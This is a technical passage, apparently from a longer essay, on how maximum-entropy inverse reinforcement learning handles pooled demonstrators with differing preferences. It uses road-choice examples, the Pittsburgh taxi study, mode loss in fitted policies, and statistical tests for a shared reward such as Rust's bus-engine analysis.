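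For this population the fitted weight has a simple formula:

w = (4m − 3.325)/(2m − 1)

where 3.325 is log(½(e⁴ + 1)). At m = 0.45 the weights are about 15 each, and at m = 0.55 they are about −11 each. They grow without limit as m approaches ½ from either side, and at exactly ½ no weights reproduce the shares. The sign turns positive again above m = 0.83, where M becomes more popular than F.

The weights are this extreme partly because only one menu was recorded. If half the recordings come from the menu with m = 0.4 and half from the one with m = 0.6, the best single reward has weights of about (0.94, 0.94). These weights are moderate and their sign is sensible, but the model now predicts 29% of trips on M in the first menu and 38% in the second, while the recorded shares are 8% and 17%.

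### Demonstrators who differ in skill or attention

Pooled demonstrators who share a goal can still break the assumption of a single chooser if they differ in skill. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. They point out that maximum likelihood tends to give high reward to whatever the demonstrators do often, even when it is a common mistake. They also prove that better data needn't fix this for maximum-entropy IRL. They construct data sets from which a different analysis can determine the right rewards as precisely as one likes. Yet under the reward that maximum-entropy IRL returns from the same data, the truly best behaviour falls short of optimal by at least a fixed amount, even though their version of the method gives each demonstrator a separate noise level. The proof shows that such data sets exist, but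 not how often real ones resemble them.

Their alternative is to keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator's behaviour is at most a stated amount worse than optimal. This suits demonstrators who differ in skill but share a goal. It still fails in the road example. If one driver always takes F, another always takes S, and the method treats both as optimal, the first driver's behaviour rules out every reward that ranks S above F, and the second's rules out every reward that ranks F above S. The remaining rewards all rank F and S equally, which is the same false indifference that the pooled likelihood gives.

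Even one person's demonstrations can come from different patterns of choice. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot starts with one set of demonstrations and then obtains a second set targeted at particular features. The standard approach pools both sets in one log-likelihood, which assumes that the person attended to the features in the same way throughout. The paper instead fits one shared reward and a separate attention vector for each set.

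That remedy reveals an ambiguity in the road example. If attention multiplies the weight on each feature, the two types could share the weights (4, 4), with type 1 attending only to speed and type 2 only to safety. They would make the same choices as drivers with weights (4, 0) and (0, 4). But under the shared weights, a road with features (0.6, 0.6) is worth 4.8, more than F or S, and both types would gain by taking it. The recorded choices can't distinguish between these interpretations, so they can't show whether the middle road is a mistake or an improvement.

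### The Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues built the method for a set of pooled demonstrations, GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The traces span 12 weeks and cover more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest and tested on the other 7,403.

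The model's 22 features counted a route's miles on each category of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns of each kind. Each trip has its own start and destination, and so its own set of possible routes, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that the weights are the same for every destination. They also used the same weights for all the drivers, and called the result the drivers' "collective utility function".

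They compared it with a planner that picks the route with the shortest estimated travel time, with the action-based model, and with maximum-margin planning, which seeks weights that make the recorded routes clearly better than the alternatives. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the real route |
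|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | not applicable |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | not applicable |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | not applicable |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on all three measures, and Ziebart and colleagues report the differences as significant at the 1% level. Its gains over the action-based model in matched distance are small, about one percentage point. The gain in log probability is more impressive, because the maximum-entropy model made the real route almost three times as likely on a typical trip. This is good evidence that a reward built from road features predicts a group's routes better than travel time alone, and that normalising over whole paths helps.

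The comparison in the table is weak evidence about any one of the 25 drivers. Each model applies a single rule to all of them, so the comparison can't measure how much pooling reduces accuracy. Ziebart and colleagues split the data by trip and didn't report accuracy by driver. The test trips come from the same mixture of drivers as the training trips, so a model that describes the mixture can score well while describing some drivers badly.

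The 70/30 mixture on two roads shows how large the difference can be. The pooled model's most likely road, F, matches 69% of all trips, but 98% of type 1's and 2% of type 2's. Log probability is a better warning sign, but only when compared with the score of a model that separates the types. The pooled fit scores −0.62 per trip, while each type's own weights would score −0.09.

In the companion paper, Ziebart and colleagues note that their algorithm can learn weights for each driver or for a group, and say that they grouped all 25 taxi drivers. One of their aims was to recommend routes that an efficient taxi driver would be likely to take, which gives some reason to pool. Separate fits would have had limited but usable data, since the first paper's training set averages about 74 trips per driver for 22 weights.

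The companion paper also contains direct evidence that drivers' preferences differ, although it comes from a different group of people. Ziebart and colleagues surveyed 21 students who drove regularly in the city and asked them to choose among marked routes under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. There were seven routes between the two places the students knew best, and no route was the favourite of more than eight students under any condition. Only six students chose the same route under every condition, while eleven chose two different routes and four chose three, so part of the variety came from the circumstances of the trip.

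The answers to one survey question show almost exactly the same false indifference as the even split. The students rated how much they liked driving through unfamiliar areas, from 1 (avoid at all costs) to 5 (always prefer), with 3 meaning that it didn't affect their choice. Of the 21 students, nine disliked it, eight liked it and four didn't care. The average rating of 2.95, seen alone, would suggest that the students were indifferent.

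A richer model in the companion paper included time of day, accidents, congestion, closures and a separate feature for each road segment. Its routes overlapped the real ones for 82.6% of the distance and matched 61.0% of trips, compared with 72.5% and 44.0% for the fastest route. The circumstances of the trip therefore probably explain some of the variation that the first model treated as random, though the richer model also trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. The mismatches on the other 39% of trips could come from differences between drivers, missing features or inconsistency, and the published figures don't separate these.

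In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues later acknowledged that behaviour in many domains is very personal and that predicting it accurately depends on personalised models. They described the change to the method as trivial, since it only requires training on an individual's own data. But a model trained on a few recordings of one person may generalise worse than one trained on many recordings of a group. They suggested borrowing data from similar people and left the methods for doing so to future work.

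In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues fitted each driver separately, using GPS records from more than 17,000 taxis in Shenzhen. They modelled where drivers go to look for passengers and estimated a vector of weights for each driver in each month studied. They used relative-entropy IRL, which Snoswell and colleagues show differs from maximum-entropy IRL only in the reference distribution it stays close to. Pan and colleagues conclude that each driver has unique preferences.

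Fitting each driver separately can't by itself show that drivers have different weights, because two estimates from limited data would differ even if the true weights were the same. The significance test that Pan and colleagues describe compares a group's weights in one month with its weights in another, so it tests for change over time rather than for differences between drivers. Some of the features Pan and colleagues use are personal, such as the distance from the driver's own home. Two drivers with identical weights on those features but different homes would still look for passengers in different parts of the city. Pooling their recordings would be harmless as long as the learner measured each driver's distance from that driver's own home.

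## When the fitted policy keeps the modes apart and when it blurs them

Whether a maximum-entropy fit keeps the demonstrators' modes apart also depends on the features. With three roads, the pooled fit could reproduce every recorded share unless m was exactly ½ for the middle road. This exception is a case of a general rule, under which a fitted car can also drive into an obstacle that every demonstrator avoided.

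### When the middle option has middling features

Suppose each feature of option C is the average of the same feature of A and B. A linear reward then gives C the average of their rewards. In the path probability of Ziebart and colleagues the reward is an exponent, so averaging two rewards means taking the geometric mean of two probabilities:

P(C) = √(P(A) × P(B))

A geometric mean lies between the two numbers it averages, so C can never be rarer than both A and B, whatever the weights and however many recordings there are.

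The obstacle example is this case when displacement is the only feature, because going straight (0) is halfway between left (−1) and right (+1). When the drivers split evenly, their average displacement is 0. A weight of 0 reproduces that average and makes all three options equally likely, so the fitted car crashes one time in three. With 70 drivers passing on the right and 30 on the left, the fitted weight is 0.64 and the car still crashes 29% of the time. The car crashes more often if it can take any displacement from −1 to +1. An even split then makes all displacements equally likely, and half of them lie within half a unit of the centre, which counts as a crash. The cloned Gaussian crashed 38% of the time by the same definition.

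Adding a second feature that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise is enough to solve the problem that makes squared-error cloning fail. If 49% of the recorded drivers pass left, 49% pass right and 2% clip the obstacle, the fit gives displacement a weight of 0 and collisions a weight of log(0.02/0.49), or about −3.2. The fitted car then passes on each side 49% of the time and crashes 2% of the time. Squared displacement would work equally well as the second feature, since it is 1 on both sides and 0 in the middle.

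The crash rate matches the data because the fitted model reproduces every feature's recorded average, and the average of a yes-or-no feature is how often the answer is yes. Any event encoded as a yes-or-no feature will therefore happen as often under the fitted model as in the recordings, averaged over all the recorded situations.

If no recording contains a collision, the likelihood keeps rising as the collision weight falls, so the fitting procedure determines the weight's final value. Ziebart and colleagues used an algorithm that acts roughly like a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. With a penalty of β per unit of weight, the best fit's crash rate exceeds the recorded rate by β. If no demonstrator crashed, a penalty of 0.01 therefore produces a car that crashes in 1% of runs.

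Anyone with the options' features can check for this problem before fitting. Linear-programming software can quickly test whether the features of an option that should be rare are a weighted average of the demonstrated options' features, with non-negative shares that sum to 1. If they are, the option can't be rarer than the rarest option in the average. If they aren't, some reward weights make it rarer than every demonstrated option, although the fit may not choose those weights.

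The middle road with m = ½ fails this test. The drivers take it on 12% of trips, but because they take F and S equally often, any fitted linear reward predicts 33%.

### Two junctions in a row

A model can reproduce how often drivers make each choice and still get the frequencies of whole journeys wrong. Suppose each driver passes two junctions in succession, both offering F, S and M with m = 0.4, and a journey's features are the sums over its two roads. The pooled fit again has weights (8.6, 8.6), and at each junction it reproduces the recorded shares of 45.9% for F, 45.9% for S and 8.2% for M.

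| Journey | Recorded | Pooled fit |
|---|---|---|
| F twice | 40.7% | 21.1% |
| S twice | 40.7% | 21.1% |
| F once and S once | 3.0% | 42.2% |
| M at least once | 15.7% | 15.7% |

A journey's reward is the sum of two road rewards, so its exponential is a product, and the model chooses the second road independently of the first. It takes F once and S once with probability 2 × 0.459², or 42%, while a real driver of either type does so with probability 2 × 0.902 × 0.017, or 3%. A real driver's two choices are also independent given the driver's type, but the pooled data don't include the type, so the first choice helps predict the second. Among recorded drivers who took F at the first junction, 89% took it again.

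The gap widens on longer journeys. Over ten such junctions, 36% of real journeys would use only F or only S, while the fitted model gives such journeys a probability below 0.1%.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) considers a related worry, that a cloned policy might make a robot cycle between two demonstrated modes within one run. Learning errors aside, the paper argues that a learner with at least as much context as the demonstrator can only produce runs that the demonstrator could have produced. Even a learner with less context shouldn't become arbitrarily jerky, it argues, because smoothness is a local property and doesn't require a long memory. On the roads, the missing context is the driver's type, and sticking to one's preferences over a whole journey isn't a local property. A fitted car could therefore drive smoothly down F and then down S.

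A learner could add a feature that is 1 when a journey includes both F and S. The fit would then reproduce the 3%, with a weight of −3.3 on the new feature and 11.7 on each of the old ones. But no driver minds changing from one kind of road to the other. The weight of −3.3 makes up for the driver's type being missing from the model, and a planner that treated it as a real preference would accept worse roads to avoid a change.

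The usual accuracy score for single choices can't detect this failure, because each choice, taken alone, has the right frequency. We can detect it by sampling complete journeys from the fitted model and comparing how often each pair of choices occurs in the sampled and recorded journeys.

### Which paths compete with which

These calculations all normalise over whole paths, whereas the action-based model normalises at each decision. In the path model, an action's probability is proportional to the sum of exp(reward) over every path that begins with that action. In the action-based model, it is proportional to exp(reward) for only the best of those paths.

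This is why the two models assign different probabilities to the three equally good paths from A to B in Ziebart and colleagues' example. In the path model, the first step shared by two of the paths is twice as likely as the other first step. In the action-based model, both first steps are equally likely, so the path that branches off alone is more likely than either of the other two.

This defect, known as label bias, can make the worst path the most likely one. If the lone path is worse than the others by 0.3, the action-based model gives it 43% and the others 29% each, while the path model gives it 27% and the others 36% each. Under the action-based model, the lone path remains the most likely until it is worse by log 2, or about 0.69. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the action-based probabilities change for the return trip from B to A, where the same paths branch in a different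 place.

Both kinds of normalisation can shift the balance between modes, although neither by itself steers a car into an obstacle. The path model does this by counting near-duplicate paths separately. Suppose there is one lane to the left of the obstacle and two to the right, all equally good. With equal rewards, the path model sends two-thirds of the cars to the right. If real drivers choose a side with equal probability and then pick a lane, half of them go left, and the path model needs a reward weight to match them. If displacement is −1 in the left lane and +1 in both right lanes, its weight is −0.35, which implies a mild preference for the left that no driver has. An action-based model whose first action is the choice of side would describe these drivers correctly.

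The list of candidate paths is therefore part of the model. For the taxi routes, Ziebart and colleagues normalised over a fixed class of reasonably good paths instead of every possible path, which saved computation and limited loops. Their results favour path normalisation for choosing routes through a city, but don't show which kind of normalisation suits choosing between lanes. To test how much the list matters, one can split a path into two nearly identical ones, refit, and measure how far the weights move.

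### From the fitted reward to a policy

In small examples, the model's path probabilities can serve as the policy. Larger problems have too many paths to list, so a second stage searches for a policy that does well under the fitted reward. This search can lose modes that are present in the fitted reward.

The two stages minimise different divergences. As Arenz and Neumann note, fitting the weights by maximum likelihood minimises the forward divergence between the demonstrators' behaviour and the model's. In the second stage the reward r is fixed. Write P for the path probabilities it defines and q for those of the policy. The reverse divergence is

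Σ q log(q/P) = Σ q log q − Σ q r + log Z

Since log Z doesn't depend on the policy, minimising this divergence is the same as maximising

Σ q r − Σ q log q

which is the expected reward plus the entropy of the policy's paths. Reinforcement learning with this objective is called maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, and *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) proves the equivalence for a reward recovered from demonstrations.

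A policy that can represent any distribution brings the divergence to zero and, like the fitted model, passes the obstacle sometimes on one side and sometimes on the other. A single Gaussian can't do this without also putting probability on the obstacle, and the penalty for that grows as collisions get worse. Keeping to one of two equally good sides lowers its entropy by log 2, or 0.69, regardless of how bad collisions are. So if collisions are bad enough, the best Gaussian stays on one side.

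A greedy planner omits the entropy term. In ordinary reinforcement learning with a fully observed state, some deterministic policy is always optimal, as Eysenbach and Levine (2021) note in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. A greedy planner can therefore pass every obstacle on the left without losing any of the reward it maximizes.

Many methods fall between these two and multiply the entropy by a temperature, which is equivalent to dividing every reward by the temperature. In the obstacle example, halving the temperature from 1 to ½ cuts crashes from 2% to 0.08%, and the policy still chooses the two sides equally often. On two roads with a 70/30 mixture of types, the same change raises the share of F from 69% to 84%, and a greedy planner raises it to 100%. Lowering the temperature is therefore a good way to remove demonstrators' mistakes, but it also removes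 the choices of minority types.

### What the policy class does in practice

Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv (2025), in *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested the second stage alone, using known rewards. One task had two equally good actions in every state. A Gaussian policy trained with the entropy term chose the same action everywhere and moved into a corner. Three diffusion policies trained with the entropy term kept both actions, but a fourth trained without it kept only one, so an expressive policy isn't enough to keep both if the objective doesn't reward varied actions.

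Their manipulation tasks show the same difference less clearly. In one, a robot could stack two cubes in either order. Sanokowski and colleagues multiplied the success rate by the entropy of the stacking order from each starting position, so a policy that always succeeded and chose each order equally often would score 1 bit. The diffusion policies scored 0.149 to 0.170 and the Gaussian policy scored 0.072. Even the better policies thus strongly favoured one order from most starting positions.

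In the other task, a robot had to push a block into place by turning it clockwise or counter-clockwise. The Gaussian policy succeeded in 84.5% of runs overall and the best diffusion policy in 98.3%. Near the starting angle at which the preferred direction changes, the Gaussian policy's success rate fell to 1.2–1.4%, while the diffusion policy's stayed above 99%. The figures near that angle come from a single training run of each method, but they suggest that a narrow policy, even one trained with the reverse divergence, may fail where two modes meet.

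The fitted policy can also stay in the middle. In *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Balim and Li (2026) built a reward with narrow peaks at −0.5 and +0.5 and a broad, slightly lower hump at 0. They proved that if a Gaussian policy starts with mean 0 and variance 0.1, its mean stays at 0 and its variance shrinks, even though each update minimises a reverse divergence. The narrow peaks contribute too little to pull a broad Gaussian towards either one. Without the Gaussian restriction, the same algorithm put probability on both peaks and later found a much larger reward beyond one of them.

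In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), a Gaussian policy that started midway between opposite goals hardly moved, while a diffusion policy headed towards different goals in different runs. *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* (2025) tested a diffusion policy on four equally good goals. The best policy under the entropy objective picks one of the four at random and goes there, and the diffusion policy came close to doing so.

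A policy that starts with all the modes can still lose some during training. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) trained policies on demonstrations that reached up to four goals, then rotated the peaks of the reward by 22.5 or 45 degrees and continued training. Standard gradient-based fine-tuning raised the success rate but reduced the number of goals the policies reached. Cloning the demonstrations and then improving the clone with a fitted reward could lose modes in the same way if the reward's peaks don't quite match the demonstrations.

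A single Gaussian at each step can still produce two routes. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (Saied, Vernade and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the mean action depends on the current position, so a small random deviation near the start grows until the path passes the obstacle on one side or the other. All 128 simulated runs got around the obstacle, some on each side. The crash rates in the obstacle example assume a single decision with no chance to correct it, which is the worst case for a Gaussian.

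The same paper replaced the last layer of two large robot policies with a Gaussian one. Across 50 simulated household tasks, the success rate fell from 58.2% to 57.6% for one policy and from 23.1% to 21.9% for the other. Both policies were cloned, with no fitted reward, but the results are a good reason to judge a policy by its complete paths instead of its distribution at one step.

Some methods run both stages together and use the current policy to estimate the behavior the current reward predicts, so a narrow policy can distort the reward itself. Arenz and Neumann show that in adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method of this kind, the reward update is guaranteed to agree with the maximum-likelihood gradient only when the policy is optimal for the current reward and also matches the demonstrators exactly. If drivers pass on both sides but a Gaussian policy always passes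 left, the policy produces too few passes on the right, and the update raises the reward for going right even if that reward was already correct.

One can find out which stage lost a mode by scoring three paths under the fitted reward, one recorded path from each side and one path straight through the middle. If the middle path scores far below the other two, the reward separates the modes and any blurring comes from the policy. The next step is to run the policy many times from the same starting state and count how often it takes each side.

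Whether a missing mode matters depends partly on how the environment might change after training. Eysenbach and Levine trained two policies to push a puck to a goal, then added a barrier. The maximum-entropy policy used many routes and often got past the barrier, while the deterministic one almost always hit it. They also prove that maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on the reward in the worst of a set of altered environments, and that this set grows with the policy's entropy. The guarantee requires training on a more pessimistic reward than the one used to evaluate the policy.

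### One reward for thirty-two good paths

A reward can also keep more modes than the policy that helped to train it. Freymuth, Becker and Neumann (2021), in *Versatile Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Cumulative Rewards*, designed a method for tasks with many good solutions. They start from the maximum-entropy assumption that a path's reward is the logarithm of its probability among the demonstrations, up to a constant. The method builds that logarithm in stages:

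1. Train a classifier to distinguish recorded paths from paths drawn according to the current reward. At its best, the classifier's output is the logarithm of how much more common a path is among the recordings than under the current reward.
2. Add that output to the reward, which raises it wherever the demonstrators went more often than the reward predicts.
3. Update a policy to follow the new reward, and repeat until the classifier can't tell the two sets apart.

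The policy is a mixture of Gaussians, but it may still miss some modes. Half of the classifier's comparison paths therefore come from a smoothed copy of the demonstrations, which covers every recorded mode.

In the first test, the true reward came from up to 50 randomly placed Gaussians in two dimensions. Freymuth and colleagues compared their method with a cloning method that also uses a mixture policy, and with an adversarial method they had adapted to use one. Their method performed best as the number of modes grew. They then trained a new policy, with as many Gaussians as the task had, on the rewards recovered by their method and by the adversarial one. In both cases, the new policy fitted the task better than the policy used in training the reward.

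In the second test, which resembles a series of obstacles, a walker takes five steps and can go up or down at each one, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally good paths. Both reward-learning methods used a policy with ten Gaussians during training, too few to give each path its own. A new policy with 25 Gaussians was then trained on each recovered reward. The one trained on the cumulative method's reward found paths that the first policy had never found, while the one trained on the adversarial method's reward mostly returned to paths already found.

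Freymuth and colleagues suspect that the smoothed copy of the demonstrations explains the difference. The adversarial method also uses a smoothed copy, but its structure gives less influence to recorded paths that its policy hasn't found.

This is good evidence that one reward can describe many equally good behaviours. But both tests are small simulations with 8,000 demonstrations drawn from a known reward, and the situation never changes. Freymuth and colleagues plausibly argue that the recovered reward would still offer good alternatives if some paths were blocked, but they didn't test this. In *Inferring Versatile Behavior from Demonstrations by Matching Geometric Descriptors*, Freymuth, Schreiber and colleagues (2022) later addressed new situations with a method that compares short geometric descriptions of the learner's and demonstrators' movements instead of the movements themselves.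 In robot tasks with varied human demonstrations, this greatly improved performance in configurations outside the training data.

A reward for whole paths can also describe the two-junction journeys correctly, because it needn't be a sum over junctions. If the reward is the logarithm of the recorded frequencies, F twice scores about 3.3 higher than F followed by S, which is close to the penalty that the extra feature received. But such a reward summarizes the pooled drivers' routes without capturing any driver's preferences. It still rates F twice and S twice equally, though every driver strongly prefers one to the other. If M was closed during the recordings, they give no sound basis for scoring it when it opens.

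## How to test whether one reward or several produced the data

If each demonstrator makes only one choice, and all choose from the same menu, a learner can never rule out that a single reward produced the data. When each option's reward is the logarithm of its share of the recorded choices, the maximum-entropy model reproduces the shares exactly, whatever they are.

On the three roads with m = 0.4, a single linear reward with weights (8.6, 8.6) predicts exactly the same shares as an even mixture of (4, 0) and (0, 4). Any set of single trips is therefore equally likely under both, so recording more of them cannot distinguish the two. The populations still differ, because every driver in the first would willingly swap F for S and no driver in the second would.

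Sometimes no linear reward fits even one menu, as when m = ½. This shows that the model is wrong, but an unrecorded bad surface on M would explain the road's unpopularity just as well as two types would. To distinguish these explanations, the learner needs a second choice from the same person or a second menu.

### Does the same demonstrator switch?

The easiest evidence to collect is a second trip by each driver. The two-junction calculation applies unchanged to two trips on different days, so 42% of drivers should take F once and S once under the single reward, against 3% under two types, a ratio of 14. Taking the same one of the two both times is 1.9 times as likely under two types as under the single reward. If there are two types, data from ten drivers with two trips each will typically favour that explanation by a factor of about 95.

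The test doesn't need a reward model. It compares the number of drivers who took the same road twice with the number after randomly shuffling the driver labels among trips with the same menu. Suppose five drivers took F twice and five took S twice. Shuffling the labels on these twenty trips gives every driver a matching pair in only 252 of 184,756 cases, or about one in 730. The recordings must show who made each trip, so a team that removes the operators' names when cleaning its data can't run the test.

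Frequent switching is weaker evidence than it looks. If every driver takes F when late and S with children in the car, many will switch between trips even though they have a strong preference on each one. Comparing only trips made in similar circumstances helps, provided the data include the circumstances that affect the choice.

Habit causes the opposite mistake. Consider three populations choosing between only roads F and S. Drivers in the first have no preference and choose independently on each trip. The second is the even mixture of types, with preference differences of +4 and −4. Drivers in the third also have no preference, but after their first trip they take the same road as last time with a probability of 96%.

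| What the learner counts | No preference | Two types | No preference, strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| F on the first trip | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same road on the first two trips | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| Back to the first road on the third trip, after a switch | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| Back to F after a closure forced one trip on S | 50% | 96% | 4% |

Data from two trips can't distinguish types from habit. Data from a third trip can, but only the drivers who switched routes on the second trip, about 35 in every thousand, provide evidence. Closing F for one trip is much more efficient because nearly every driver who started on F then provides evidence. The forced trip resets a driver's habit but doesn't change a type 1 driver's preference.

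A habit built up over years might survive one forced trip. The learner can then improve S step by step and record when the driver switches from F. A driver who switches only once the improvement is worth 4 behaves on these two roads as if he had a preference of that size. The difference still matters on a new road, since a preference for speed applies to any fast road, whereas a habit of taking F does not.

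Economists have the same difficulty with unemployment. People who have been out of work for longer are less likely to find a job in the next month. Unemployment itself may lower their chances, or the people who find jobs easily may have already left the pool. Heckman and Singer showed in 1984 that conclusions drawn from one spell of unemployment per person depended heavily on the distribution the analyst assumed for unobserved differences between people. Their alternative estimates a set of discrete types, and the share of each, from the data.

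### How many repeated choices are enough?

Data from two trips per driver can show that there is more than one type of driver, but can't determine what the types are. Suppose half of the drivers take F on 80% of trips and the other half take it on 20%. Then 34% of drivers take F twice, 34% take S twice and 32% take one of each. The figures are exactly the same if 36% of drivers take F on 90% of trips and the other 64% take it on 27.5%. Data from a third trip can distinguish the two populations, since 26.0% of drivers in the first take F all three times, compared with 27.6% in the second.

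Two types of driver have three unknowns, which are each type's probability of taking F and the share of drivers in the first type. Estimating them takes at least three trips per driver on an unchanged menu, because the number of trips on F has only two free probabilities when each driver makes two trips, and three when each makes three. Three types have five unknowns, so they need at least five trips.

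Variation in the situation can replace some of the repetition. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) proves that three periods are enough in a simple case where the observed situation evolves by the same rule for every type. The situation must also be able to take at least as many values as there are types, and changes in it must shift the types' choice probabilities in sufficiently different ways. On the roads, varying the speed of F from day to day could meet this last condition, because type 1 would respond and type 2 would hardly do so.

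Kasahara and Shimotsu also allow the last choice to affect the next one, as a habit does. Six periods are then enough if the rule for choosing stays the same over time and the past affects each choice only through the most recent period. That would cover the habit in the table but not one that builds up over years.

These results are about identification, meaning what a learner could work out from the exact probability of every sequence of choices. In practice, the learner has to estimate those probabilities, and telling 26.0% from 27.6% takes data from thousands of drivers.

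### Does the fitted reward predict a changed menu?

If the recordings are anonymous, a second menu can partly replace repeated choices. The learner fits the reward to choices from one menu and uses it to predict choices from the other. Holding out random trips from the first menu won't help, because the pooled fit predicts those correctly. When the better middle road opened, the pooled fit predicted that 74% of trips would use it, but only 17% did. Twenty trips would usually be enough to reveal an error of that size.

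A wrong prediction is evidence against a single reward only if the first menu determined the weights. Recordings of F and S alone don't determine them. If M then opens with m = 0.6, the equally good fits (0, 0), (2, 2) and (50, 50) predict that 33%, 43% and almost 100% of trips will use it. If one of these predictions fails, that is little evidence against the other fits, so the learner should refit to both menus and check whether any single reward reproduces both.

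Changing a road's features also doesn't rule out a nonlinear reward that everyone shares. Such a reward could rate M 1.7 below the other roads when m is 0.4 and 0.9 below them when m is 0.6, which would match the pooled shares on both menus.

Removing a road is a more demanding test, because it tests all single-reward models at once, whether or not the reward is linear. In the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of trips on S to trips on M is exp(reward of S − reward of M). This doesn't depend on F, so the ratio has to stay the same if the city closes F. On the menu with m = 0.4, any single reward that fits the recorded shares predicts that M will get 15% of trips after the closure. With two types of driver, M gets 46%, because type 1 drivers mostly move from F to M, their next-fastest road, and type 2 drivers mostly stay on S.

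This prediction holds even if the learner left out a fixed feature, since a bad surface on M lowers its reward equally before and after the closure. But it may fail if the trips themselves change. For example, if snow closed F, the drivers may want something different that day.

The ratio can also change when everybody has the same preference, if some options are near-duplicates. The drivers in the earlier example all have the same preference, and they pick a side of the obstacle at random and then a lane, with one lane on the left and two on the right. If one right lane closes, a single reward fitted to their earlier choices predicts that two-thirds will go left, but only half do.

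### Several environments

In tasks with many steps, the equivalent of a changed menu is a changed environment, such as a robot floor that has become more slippery. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when demonstrators in different environments determine a reward that they share. Write π(a|s) for a demonstrator's probability of action a in state s, T for the transition probabilities, γ for the discount factor and λ for the temperature. The reward then satisfies

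r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where v(s) is the long-run value of being in state s. With one demonstrator, any choice of v gives a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, so there is one free number for every state.

A second demonstrator in another environment has a different value function v but, by assumption, the same reward r. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives one equation for every state-action pair, so |S| states and |A| actions give |S| × |A| equations in 2|S| unknowns. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined, up to adding a constant, exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1. On a grid of 100 squares with four actions, changing either how often moves go astray or the discount factor was enough to meet this condition.

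Rolland and colleagues assume a shared reward without testing it, but their equations can be used to test it. The system for the grid has 400 equations and a rank of 199, so two policies must satisfy 201 conditions if one reward produced both. Demonstrators with different rewards would usually violate some of them. With real recordings the policies are estimates, so the learner would need to allow for sampling error. Demonstrators who share a reward but act at different temperatures would also violate the conditions.

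Some ambiguity remains however many environments the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues show that no number of demonstrators can determine the reward if part of the state, such as the wind, changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, a bonus for windy days wouldn't change anyone's behaviour, so the learner couldn't infer it from demonstrations.

Predictions can still be correct despite that ambiguity. A second rank condition holds exactly when every reward compatible with the observed demonstrators gives an optimal policy in a particular new environment. In a 400-state grid with wind, four demonstrators under different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal policy for a new pattern, although their demonstrations did not determine the reward. If this condition holds and a prediction still fails, ambiguity can't be the reason, and the learner should doubt the assumption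 of a shared reward or another part of the model.

### Do separate fits beat the pooled fit?

If the learner can group the recordings by demonstrator, location or employer, it can fit weights to each group and compare the result with the pooled fit. For two groups the likelihood-ratio statistic is

2[ℓ₁(ŵ₁) + ℓ₂(ŵ₂) − ℓ(ŵ)]

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the groups' total log-likelihoods at their own best weights, and ℓ is the total for everyone at the pooled weights. Separate fits always do at least as well, so the statistic is never negative. If the true weights are equal and the groups are large, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra weight. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as large when the weights are equal.

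Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used this test on the decisions of one man, Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. Rust used these decisions to infer the cost of a replacement and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage. His model assigns probabilities to decisions by the same exponential rule as maximum-entropy IRL. The data cover 104 buses and 8,156 monthly observations.

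Rust compared a pooled fit with separate fits for the newer buses and for a group bought in 1975. The test statistic was 85.46 with four degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁷, so he concluded that the cost parameters differ between the groups. Zurcher acted as if monthly running costs rose by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on the older ones.

The evidence about costs is much weaker than that p-value suggests. Two of the four parameters describe how far the buses travel in a month, which isn't part of Zurcher's reward. Rust also reports log-likelihoods for the replacement decisions alone, and these give a statistic of about 8.6 with two degrees of freedom and a p-value of about 0.014. If the cost curve is cubic instead of linear, the statistic is 5.1 with four degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.27. These figures are approximate because a later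 replication, *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, corrected data-processing discrepancies, which modestly changed the log-likelihoods.

The same records show that fitting each bus separately can hide a difference between groups. When Rust gave each of the 104 buses its own mileage parameters, the likelihood-ratio statistic against pooling them all was 338 with 309 degrees of freedom, which is not significant (p = 0.12). But his log-likelihoods for just the newer buses and the 1975 group give a statistic of 77 with two degrees of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence that the two groups differ. Separate weights for each of the 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers would add 24 × 22 = 528 parameters, which could likewise hide a real difference between, say, day and night drivers. It is better to test a grouping that there is some reason to suspect.

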